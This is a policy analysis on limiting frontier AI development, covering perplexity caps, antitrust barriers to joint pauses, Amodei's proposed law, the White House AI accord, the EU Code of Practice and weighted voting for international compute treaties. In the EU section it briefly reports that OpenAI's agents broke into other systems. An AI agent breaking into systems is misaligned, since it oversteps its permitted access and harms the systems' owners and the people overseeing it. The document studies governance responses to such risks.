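They suggest using perplexity as the measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's scores on 22 November as losses. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, and a lower loss means better prediction. OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when its models began solving open mathematical problems, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the models gave the correct next fragment of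 text an average probability (a geometric mean) of about 37% at a loss of 0.99 and 47% at 0.76.

Publishing these numbers showed competitors where OpenAI stood, and some independent evaluators welcomed it. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric for setting limits. But Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's score barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because the company's progress came mainly from later stages of training. A limit set at GPT-4's score would have permitted most of that progress.

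Kaplan answered for Anthropic on 4 December. He published Anthropic's loss curve, said he was eager to work on shared measures, and agreed that loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he argued that if labs capped only pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path".

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would remain under such a cap. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov concludes that a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, since labs that could no longer improve pretraining would work harder on everything else. He isn't sure the result applies to the leading labs' private models.

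The labs' scores also can't be compared directly, because OpenAI measures its loss on internal code that it keeps out of training, while Anthropic uses its own codebase. A lab that tested itself on harder code would get a worse score and appear further from the limit. According to The Rupture Brief, Kaplan suggests placing evaluators inside the labs. They could run one secret test on every lab's models, which would make the scores comparable. A perplexity limit would probably slow development somewhat, but the labs would need a second limit on later training to slow it much more.

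### Why a joint pause may be illegal

American companies might break the law by agreeing to a common limit on AI development. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most such agreements by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms, but condemn a few kinds without hearing any justification. A standard example is an agreement between competitors to limit output. A coordinated pause is, in form, an agreement by competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

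A plaintiff suing under Section 1 of the Sherman Act must prove that an agreement exists, which is hard to do when a lab stops on its own. If several labs sign commitments, notify one another of dangerous results, submit to inspection and accept penalties for cheating, the plaintiff has both the agreement and its terms in writing. These measures would help the labs trust a pause, but they would also strengthen the case against them.

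Felstead tests this on a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause work on it, and other developers would hear of the result and pause work on similar models. The developers would then investigate the danger and resume once they had met agreed safety thresholds. The antitrust risk depends on who decides to pause.

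| Version of the scheme | Who decides | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each lab, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Formal agreement | The labs, which commit to one another | High; a court might condemn it outright |
| Common auditor | An auditor with a separate contract with each lab | Lower, but one lab's failed test still holds back another lab's product |
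| Legal duty | The legislature | Largely gone |

A compute threshold would probably add to the risk, because the companies would have to agree on the figure and exchange data about their compute. Anthropic's June pledge is harder to classify because it is unilateral but invites rivals to respond. A plaintiff might argue that matching promises followed by matching pauses amounted to an agreement.

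The labs could argue that a pause protects the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would make buildings less safe. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead allows that judges might treat AI more generously, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who have no dealings with the labs. No court has ruled on a pause of this kind. Until one does, a company's lawyers would have to consider years of litigation, triple damages and lawsuits by state attorneys general, who would not be bound by a federal promise of leniency.

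Altman said in September that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing AI safety. That is plausible for much of the work, such as admitting evaluators or testing models, because each company can do it alone. Amodei wrote in the same week that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. The two statements are compatible if Altman meant safety work and Amodei meant a joint slowdown. But OpenAI's proposal of 30 November is for limits that labs agree on, which is much closer to the conduct Felstead describes.

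Pachocki's version may reduce the legal risk. As Kaplan summarises it, each lab would individually adopt the common limits and commit not to cross one until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. This resembles the voluntary form of Alaga and Schuett's scheme and has the same defect, since a lab that broke its own limit would face no penalty.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors, and several respondents have asked them to protect joint safety work. New guidance could identify the kinds of pause that deserve a full hearing instead of automatic condemnation. That would help, but private plaintiffs and states could still sue. Felstead does not want a general antitrust exemption, because the industry is already concentrated and companies could use safety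 as cover for ordinary collusion.

### Amodei's case for a law

If Congress required every frontier developer to stop at a specified level of capability, their compliance would not be an antitrust conspiracy. A rival could no longer block a halt by refusing to pledge, because the law would bind it anyway, much as Greece's parliament bound bondholders who had never agreed to a vote.

Amodei once relied mainly on what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic adopts a safety practice, recruits choose the company because of it, and competitors copy it to avoid losing staff. Altman's quick agreement to admit evaluators is a good example. But rivals have a reason not to copy a practice that slows a company down. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Amodei warned in his November essay that big technology companies should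 not be trusted to regulate themselves. Unlike a voluntary scheme, a legal duty also binds unwilling companies.

His demands have grown during the year. In June Amodei wrote that transparency laws, chip controls and data collection were "not enough", and asked for mandatory testing for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. In November he proposed five principles for a federal law:

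- Companies assess the risks of their models.
- They submit to testing and audits.
- They admit embedded evaluators.
- They observe speed limits that prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.
- The law paces development at the frontier as a whole.

OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (September 2026) also calls for national and international standards, with shared measurements and incident reporting, and for the United States to take the lead.

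Congress has made little progress. Republicans have mostly followed President Trump, who has dismissed calls for regulation. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and their leaders have supported a bill, but overriding a Trump veto would require two-thirds of each chamber. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals have met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

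An American law also would not bind a Chinese lab. Amodei would deal with China by agreement, starting with a ban on narrow uses such as making biological weapons. He expects an agreement on testing models before release to be harder to reach, and a speed limit for AI that improves itself to be harder still. He argues that each country would lose little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and compares this to Cold War limits on missiles, which left each side able to deter the other. The comparison works only if each government can count what the other has, and Favaro and Clark consider training runs much harder to detect than missiles.

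### Would the leader write the rules?

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted in June that Amodei's proposals would bring accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) made that argument after the September essay. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere, but thinks Amodei supports regulation only where it gives Anthropic an advantage. Amodei wants the government to require testing and audits that Anthropic already carries out, so its competitors would bear most of the cost of adapting. Economists call the general problem regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the rules that govern it.

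The charge is stronger against some of his proposals than others. Mandatory testing would be a light burden on companies that already test their models, but a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one would also be a heavy burden on the company with the best model. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard suggested a harder test of the leader's motives in a post that Willison (2026) reprinted in June. Under his rule, the lab with the top-ranked model could not use it to work on frontier AI, but everyone else could. Howard opposes slowing down and offered the rule to show that Anthropic had exempted itself from its own argument. Anthropic's wait is a small step towards his rule, because it holds back the company's own research for 14 days.

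Karpf's sharpest criticism is about who will pay the evaluators, and how well. If they earn a fraction of what the staff beside them earn, he expects many to apply for jobs at the company they are checking. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse, and quotes another critic who says that METR's authority at Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows it. Using evaluators from several organisations would reduce the risk that one becomes too close to the company, but Anthropic would still choose whom to admit.

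Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent for evaluators who work inside the companies they check. Karpf replies that banks accept those supervisors because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. That is a strong objection to voluntary evaluators, but it also supports Amodei's request for a law. Their remaining disagreement is over who should write that law. Karpf wants legislators and regulators to write it without letting the labs set the terms.

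## Voluntary codes with and without a law behind them

Amodei asked for a law partly because a rival can ignore a voluntary scheme. Six US companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, and no law would have bound them if they had declined. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 was also voluntary, but a company that refused it still had to obey the EU's AI Act. Meta refused the EU code, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was the main author of the White House accord.

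### The White House Accord

Zuckerberg had the idea after talking to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, at a state dinner for China's president, as Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, and Politico both reported. He sent round a draft before the White House lunch where the executives agreed on it, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. President Trump signed it with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

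- Internal controls track a model's abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also stop models from breaking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

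The accord does not limit compute or the release of models, and a company that ignores it faces no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding". The Associated Press reported that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or had promised to (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

The original text had no dates, but on 3 December the administration's AI task force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, agreed on some with the six companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates.

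| What each company agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up a safety team of its own staff | End of December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical controls | End of December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to convene a board committee to review compliance | End of January 2027 |

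The auditors have no deadline for finishing. They may also start a month before the standards they are meant to audit against exist, and because those standards are internal, a company could pass by setting them low. The last commitment is even weaker, since the companies only "will aim to" hold the board meeting. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reprints this White House wording from Reuters.

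Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch, but neither company signed the accord. Both companies train their own models and supply computing power to signatories. Every signatory is American, so France's Mistral and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are also outside it. None of these companies lost anything by staying out. Their absence did not delay the accord either, because it had no minimum membership and required so little that signatories hardly needed their rivals to sign.

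Some outside experts accepted this approach. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord tried to balance regulation with room to innovate, including in safety methods. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. The accord's central promise is that the companies will check themselves. Asked why anyone should trust them, Trump said, "Because they're outstanding people," which does little to answer Pascal's objection.

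### One objection in the Senate

Earlier the same day, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, tried to pass a bill that would have bound all frontier developers, whether or not they signed anything. He asked for unanimous consent, which passes a bill without a recorded vote unless a senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected, which blocked the bill, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

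Warner's bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable technical standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before release and adopt a safety plan. They would have had to report safety incidents within 30 days, or 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, puts the proposed fines at up to $250,000 per violation per day.

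Cruz said he shared the concern about safety and was working on his own bill on catastrophic risk with the Republican leader, John Thune, and a Democrat, Amy Klobuchar. He thought Warner's version gave the board and the Commerce Department too much power and wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the growing number of state AI laws. These positions sound like a holdout bargaining for better terms. His description of AI as a race with China sounds more like opposition to restraint itself, and it would take a negotiation to find out which matters more to him.

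That negotiation was going badly. Everett and Gold (2026) reported that morning in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that senators might not even introduce a joint bill before the November election. Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that Warner promised to keep trying.

The defeat is weak evidence of how many senators wanted the bill. Senators often request unanimous consent knowing that somebody will object, because it forces an opponent to do so in public. Without unanimous consent, most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate, so 41 senators can block one. Warner said every member he had talked to, in either party, thought Congress needed to act. Agreeing on a bill is much harder, though. Josh Hawley, a Republican, supported mandatory testing of new models, while his colleague Thom Tillis suggested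 starting with industry self-regulation and some form of certification.

The accord may have made a law less urgent. Asked about legislation after the White House lunch, Johnson committed to none and praised the industry's "statement of principles." In 2002 the threat of an IMF bankruptcy treaty helped push majority clauses into bond contracts, and the companies may likewise have hoped to head off a law. The evidence for that motive is weaker than in the bond case, since press accounts trace the accord to a dinner conversation and its text says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

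The United States does have some binding rules. California passed a law in 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. It is narrower than Warner's bill, which would have had a federal board review finished models before release.

### Refusing the European code

The EU began with the law. The AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based. Since August 2025 these companies have had to document their models, adopt a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models, which the Act presumes to include any trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, must also test the models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect them against theft.

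The Act states these duties in general terms. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security that explain how to meet them. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed it. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright provisions overreach. No large Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

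Meta's refusal to sign the code did not exempt it from any obligation in the Act. Under Article 53, a signatory can rely on the code to show compliance, while a company that hasn't signed must do so by other adequate means.

| | Company that signs | Company that refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Duties under the Act | All that apply to its models | The same |
| Proof of compliance | Follows the code | Devises its own method, which the Commission assesses |
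| Supervision | Mainly checks that it follows the code | Probably more requests for information |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The same |

The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that a company outside the code could compare its own measures with those in the code and explain the gaps. Meta may therefore have to work through the code it rejected, and xAI may have to do the same for transparency and copyright. A company that refuses to sign keeps the freedom to argue that a particular measure in the code is unnecessary, which may be worth the extra work if it thinks the code exceeds the law.

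### What the Commission has done about refusers

Refusal had even milder consequences in the first year. The duties applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies received them. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that the questions covered security and copyright but did not name the companies, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It is therefore not public whether Meta or xAI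 received one.

The copyright requests are the closest thing to action against companies that refused the code. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, describes them as aimed especially at companies that had skipped voluntary talks with the AI Office or had not published the required summary of their training data. Skipping talks is different from refusing the code, and the blog is a weak source, but the pattern is what the 2025 guidelines would suggest. The Commission can fine a company for breaking the Act or answering a request with false information, but not for declining to sign the code. No fine appears to have followed the requests by early December.

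Companies that signed the code have still drawn warnings from the Commission. On 11 September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into other systems, the Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told developers to "get their house in order". He said that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly over specific incidents. Regnier mentioned close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had signed the code.

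The EU has meanwhile postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems by sixteen months (Brinsa, 2026, *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof*). Those rules cover uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so the delay does not affect the duties on general-purpose models. Models released before those duties began in August 2025 have a separate grace period. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 and has until August 2027 to bring it into compliance. Any model it has released in Europe since August 2025 has no grace period.

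The postponement still matters for companies that refuse the code. In July 2025, dozens of European companies had asked for a two-year pause, and they got part of what they wanted. Where a law binds everyone, a company gains little by refusing the code but may gain a lot by persuading legislators to delay or weaken the law.

### What a refuser saves

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law requires proper safety controls, which cost a developer 10 a year. Proving compliance costs 1 if the developer follows the code and 3 if it uses its own method. If the code also requires extras that cost 4, signing costs 15 in total and refusing costs 13. The developer refuses to sign, but it still runs the controls because the law requires them.

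Without a law, signing costs 10 and refusing costs nothing, so a company will sign only if the goodwill of customers, staff or the government is worth more than 10 to it. A drafter who wants signatures therefore has to keep the cost of complying low. If the code asks only for steps worth 1 beyond what companies already do, many will sign, and the public gains about 1 from each. The accord looks much like this, so its six signatures are weak evidence that companies would voluntarily accept a costly limit.

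The European half of the example assumes that a holdout obeys the law, and whether it would depends on the penalty. A fine of 3% would be $6 billion for a company with $200 billion in revenue. Under Warner's bill, a single violation at $250,000 a day would have cost about $91 million over a year, which a company of that size could treat as a business expense unless it committed many violations.

A large fine also works only against a company with something to lose in Europe. The Commission could order a Chinese company to withdraw a model from the EU, but if the company has no European revenue and anyone can download the weights elsewhere, the Commission has about as much leverage as Argentina's creditors had before they targeted the clearing systems. A company can also withhold some of its products from Europe. In 2024 Meta held back its new multimodal models, which handle images as well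 as text, from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. Few companies would do that with their main product, because Europe is a large market.

The Act is also weaker on models that a company keeps to itself, since its duties apply mainly to models offered in the EU. The accord is broader because its internal controls are supposed to cover training as well as deployment. It would cover a company that quietly used an unreleased model for its own research, but only the company's staff, its board and an auditor it had chosen could object.

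Meta thinks the European code demands more than the law does, while associations of authors, publishers and musicians complained in July 2025 that it did too little to protect their work. Objections to the accord are mostly about who enforces it. Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked on the Senate floor whether companies heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" would restrain themselves at the expense of their share price. The European Commission does not have to rely on companies restraining themselves, but it has not yet shown that it will fine a large American developer.

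## Which bond voting rules would work for compute and deployment limits

The European code is backed by a law, but no legislature has authority over governments. If several governments shared a limit on AI and one of them opposed tightening it, the others would have only the voting rule they had agreed at the start and some way of making the outvoted government comply. Bond lawyers have worked on such rules for more than twenty years, and some of what they wrote applies to AI limits.

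### Voters, weights, obedience and exit

| Case | Who votes | Weight of each vote | What makes the loser obey | What leaving costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds with a pooled majority clause | Bondholders, but not the debtor | Principal owned | The vote changes the loser's own claim | The market price; the buyer takes on the same terms |
| Montreal Protocol adjustments | Member states | One each, with majorities in two groups | Fear of losing trade | One year's notice, then trade restrictions |
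| Whaling convention | Member states | One each | Nothing, if it objects in time | Little; Iceland came back on better terms |
| NPT extension, 1995 | Member states | One each | The treaty continues unless a member leaves | Three months' notice; for North Korea, sanctions after its first test |
| Book draft | 15 council members | One each | Loss of chip supplies, then force | 12 months' notice and the state's chip clusters |
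| Two-power draft | United States and China | One each | Neither can lose a vote | The same as in the book draft |

Only the bond vote is self-enforcing, because a government that loses a vote on training still has the chips and engineers to continue. The treaties mostly avoided this problem by seeking consensus or, in the whaling convention, by letting members opt out.

Finke expects great powers in an AI agreement to comply mainly to protect their reputations, but the treaties in the same survey have a mixed record. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and Russia suspended its participation in the New START nuclear treaty. Only 57 of the 194 parties to the Paris climate agreement had filed their new emissions plans by September 2025, seven months after the deadline. Economic models of treaties offer little guidance on outvoted members. In the standard approach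 that *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) reviews, members act as a single player and maximise their joint welfare, so no member is ever outvoted.

Principal is a fair measure of what a restructuring costs a bondholder. Compute is the nearest equivalent for a training limit, because the limit most restricts whoever has the most chips. But compute is a bad measure of who would suffer in a disaster, since countries with no chips would suffer too, and they could reasonably ask for one vote each.

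An AI agreement also has no equivalent of the debtor, who stays out of a bond vote. Every party voting on a training limit would be bound by it along with its rivals, so a party could use its vote to handicap a competitor.

### A five-party vote to tighten a limit

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), by Miotti and Wasil, describes a proposal for governments to meet in Geneva at least once a year to review their training limit. In a hypothetical meeting of this kind, five parties have votes in proportion to their shares of the members' compute: A has 55%, B 20%, C 12%, D 8% and E 5%. They are voting on whether to cut the maximum legal size of a training run by two-thirds. B, which is trying to catch up with A, opposes the cut.

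| Rule | Smallest groups that can pass the cut | Who can block it alone |
|---|---|---|
| 75% of all compute | A and B; or A, C and D | A |
| Two-thirds of all compute, plus a majority of compute among A and B and another among C, D and E | A and any two of C, D and E | A |
| The same, but A and B each vote as a separate class | A, B and any two of C, D and E | A or B |

Under the 75% rule, which works like the bond market's single-limb vote, A, C and D together hold exactly 75%, so their vote binds B. E has no influence, because no coalition needs its 5% to reach the threshold. B can still have influence, because A and B could pass a cut over the objections of the other three.

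The second rule adds a vote within each class to the overall vote, like the bond clause that adds a vote within each series. This does not protect B, the second-largest developer in the agreement. A holds 73% of the compute in the class it shares with B, so it carries that class alone. With any two of the smaller parties, A also has at least 68% overall, so B could never change a result. C, D and E gain instead, because two of them together can block any proposal.

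Giving B its own class solves B's problem but brings back the holdout problem. How the parties are divided into classes therefore matters more than whether the threshold is 75% or two-thirds, and they would have to agree on the classes before anyone joined. A government in B's position would probably refuse to sign without its own class.

### National shares of compute

Real shares are more lopsided than in the example. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself.

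| Measure | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips since 2022, as of October 2026 | 72% | 10% | 18% |
| Performance of GPU clusters, May 2025 | About 75% | 15% | About 10% |
| Forecast for 2031 | About 69% | 15% | 16% |

The middle row comes from an earlier Epoch AI dataset, and the last from Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*. In every row, the United States could pass a two-thirds vote alone. To pass a 75% vote, it would need three more percentage points on the latest estimate and possibly none on the 2025 estimate. China could not block a 75% vote without allies in any row, and on the latest estimate it would need the support of nearly all the rest of the world.

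These estimates are also less reliable than a bond register. Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100s were smuggled to China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of China's total. If China has 10% of the world's compute at the median, it has roughly 8% at the low end and 14% at the high end. Beijing would have to declare smuggled chips to claim votes for them.

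Weighting votes by compute would also reward parties for buying more of it. The amount sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, a party with a 20% share that bought nothing for a year would drop to 8%, so it would lose most of its vote by showing restraint. Weights fixed at signing would soon be badly out of date.

A fund that wants to block a bond vote can buy more bonds, but if votes were weighted by compute, China could not easily buy more chips to do the same. To block a vote that requires 75% approval, it would have to triple its stock of chips while everyone else bought none. Washington licenses sales of the best foreign chips to China, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The United States would therefore have something close to the power to decide how many votes China could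 hold, which no bondholder has over another.

Basing company votes on compute ownership would favour owners such as Oracle over renters such as Anthropic, although the renters train many of the models the limit is about. According to Epoch AI's calculations, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The top AI labs use only a minority of it.

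### Intelsat's weighted votes

Governments have accepted votes this unequal before. Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites, began in 1964 with votes weighted by each member's expected use. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by the research group Forethought, suggests Intelsat as a template for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as able as the best people at almost all economically relevant mental work.

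The United States started with 60.1% of the votes. New members could receive no more than 17% in total, which kept the American share above 50.5%. Fourteen types of important decision needed American support plus 12.5% of the votes from other members. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the additional 12.5% fell to 8.5% if the members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held 8.5%, so the European members could delay such a decision but not block it permanently.

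In the five-party example, A would have the role of the United States. It could pass a decision at once with B, or with any two of C, D and E. C's 12% alone would be half a point too little at first, but enough after 60 days. B could never block a decision. Bond clauses lack this waiting period, which is useful because it gives objectors time to bargain without giving them a veto.

Intelsat's members made most decisions unanimously. New agreements in 1973 capped the American vote at 40%, however much the country used the system. Both sides had expected this, since American negotiators had accepted less influence later in exchange for speed and control at the start. If votes were allocated by today's compute, with the same cap and the excess American votes divided among the others in proportion, China would have about 21% and the other countries 39%. China would then need only about four more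 points to block a 75% vote.

The Intelsat precedent may not apply to limits on AI. A member that lost an Intelsat vote still got satellite service and a return on its investment, whereas a member that loses a vote on AI training gives something up. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but concluded that they lacked the technology. China, by contrast, has the technology to develop AI on its own. Intelsat's satellites also worked just as well without the Soviet Union, which stayed out and launched a competitor in 1971 that remained small.

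### Controlled votes, equal terms and a fixed pool

Bond contracts exclude votes that the debtor controls. Compute needs a similar rule because companies own data centres abroad. If 4 of C's 12 points come from data centres that A's companies own, and the treaty excludes those 4, then A, C and D have 71 of 96 votes, or 74%, and B is no longer bound unless E joins them. The drafters would have to decide whether to assign such compute to the owner's country or the host's. Either choice is defensible, because the owner can move its workloads and the host can cut off the electricity.

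*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes how a majority could write a rule that slows a type of chip or model used mainly by one country, either for political reasons or to force a leader to share its technology. The bond market's "uniformly applicable" condition would help prevent this. A treaty could set the same limit on operations for everyone, and it should count them the same way for every brand of chip.

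Equal terms still hurt some parties more than others, as they did when Greece restructured its debt and holders of its shortest bonds lost the most. If the parties capped everyone's total training compute at 10 points, A would lose 45, B 10 and C 2, while D and E could vote yes and lose nothing. If everyone cut by one-fifth, A would lose 11, B 4 and E 1. Parties with little compute will tend to prefer the flat cap, and those with a lot will tend to prefer the proportional cut.

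A dispute like Argentina's over redesignation could also arise in an AI agreement. Suppose A, D and E vote for the cut and B and C vote against. The 68% in favour falls short of the required 75%. If the chair could then remove B from the pool, the same votes would be 85% of the remaining 80 points. C would be bound despite voting against the cut, and A, D and E would have promised restraint while B carried on. The safeguard in Argentina's new bonds would not prevent this, because it allows redesignation when more than two-thirds of the original pool approved. An AI agreement should let everyone vote again whenever a party drops out, since the value of each promise depends on the others.

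Article XIV of the *If Anyone Builds It* draft treaty rightly requires a full amendment to change the voting procedure. If votes were weighted by compute, the definition of compute would need the same protection, because a new way of counting chips could change the outcome of a vote.

### Limits on release and sale

Deployment limits require much less from the holdout, because members can bar a non-signer's product from their markets. Compute is no longer the natural voting weight, since the members' leverage comes from their customers. A group of governments with big markets and few chips could set the rule.

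Suppose a developer in country B earns 70 at home and 30 in the member countries, and complying with the members' release rule costs 10. It will comply to keep the 30, even if B voted against the rule or never signed the agreement. If it earned only 5 in the member countries, it would withdraw from them. Chinese firms may be closer to the second case, since Epoch AI reports that the six leading ones together earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Even a developer that complies can keep selling an unrestricted version at home. That hardly matters if the rule protects consumers, but a model that helps hackers can harm people in countries that never allowed its sale.

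The right threshold depends on whether a mistake can be reversed. A government that wrongly takes a hosted model off the market can let it return the next month, so a simple majority could order a temporary withdrawal. Nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) would require two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founding members for major decisions, including the release of weights. The United States would have 52% of the votes and the other eight founders 15% between them. If all votes counted, the founders' 67% would barely be enough, and they would need votes from other members if one typical founder voted no.

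The same plan would encrypt the weights and divide the parts among the founders, so that two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could use them. Because the losing side could not use the weights on its own, this is the closest to a self-enforcing vote in any of the AI proposals. It works only for models the project builds. The voters would also have to be governments, because rival companies voting on one another's releases would raise antitrust problems.

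### If a great power loses the vote

No court can make Washington or Beijing obey a vote it has lost. The best reply to this objection is that a well-designed rule never requires it. With 55% of the compute, A can block any decision, so the other members never have to coerce the one party they can't. The rule binds only parties that depend on A's chips or markets, which may not include China. If it doesn't, China needs a veto too, and majority voting governs only the remaining members, much as in the two-power draft.

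Aarne and Petrie propose fitting AI chips with a tamper-resistant processor that enforces an agreed set of rules. New rules would need digital signatures from some number of governments. Each version of the rules would expire after, say, three months, and a chip without a valid version would lock. An outvoted state would have to install the new rules or lose the use of its chips. This is close to how a collective action clause binds outvoted bondholders to a bond's new terms.

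They nevertheless favour giving major states a veto, because a state without a blocking share would fear rules aimed at it. They allow that governments might accept a supermajority if they were unsure which of them would be outvoted. If expired chips fell back to basic rules that still allowed ordinary work, states would lose less when outvoted. But this fallback would be hard to build at first, and a major state would still not accept an indefinite ban on frontier research. The system also could not stop a country from making unrestricted chips in its own factories.

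Their paper also has a model that suggests how far a majority could push. Staying in the agreement is worth 1 to each side. Winning an AI race is worth *W*, an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe with probability *p*, and the first to cheat wins with probability *q*. Cooperation holds if

*W* × (1 − *p*) × *q* < 1.

With Aarne and Petrie's example figures, *W* = 1.5 and *p* = 0.1, staying in the agreement is worth more than cheating as long as *q*, the cheater's chance of winning the race, is below 0.74. Losing a vote lowers the value of staying below 1. If the others detect cheating so quickly that the cheater has only an even chance of winning, cheating is worth 0.675, and a majority could take away almost a third of the value of membership before the loser preferred to cheat. If slow detection raises *q* to 0.7, the majority could take only about 5%. The model treats losing the race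 as no better than catastrophe, which probably makes cheating look less attractive than it is. Even so, it implies that drafters should allow majority votes on big questions only where inspection is fast.

### Votes to loosen a limit

Under the 75% rule, A and B could also outvote C, D and E to raise the limit and race. C, D and E would then face the dangers of a race without the chips to compete. The obvious remedy is a higher threshold for loosening the limit.

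Suppose lowering the limit takes two-thirds of the votes and raising it takes 85%. A and C could then lower it with 67%. Raising it would take A, B and either C or both D and E, so B alone could block an increase, and so could C and D together. By Epoch AI's figures, the United States and China would together have 82% of the votes and would need some support from other countries to raise the limit. But the United States could also lower everyone's limit on its own, so a real treaty would have to require some votes from other countries to lower it, as Intelsat did for its important decisions.

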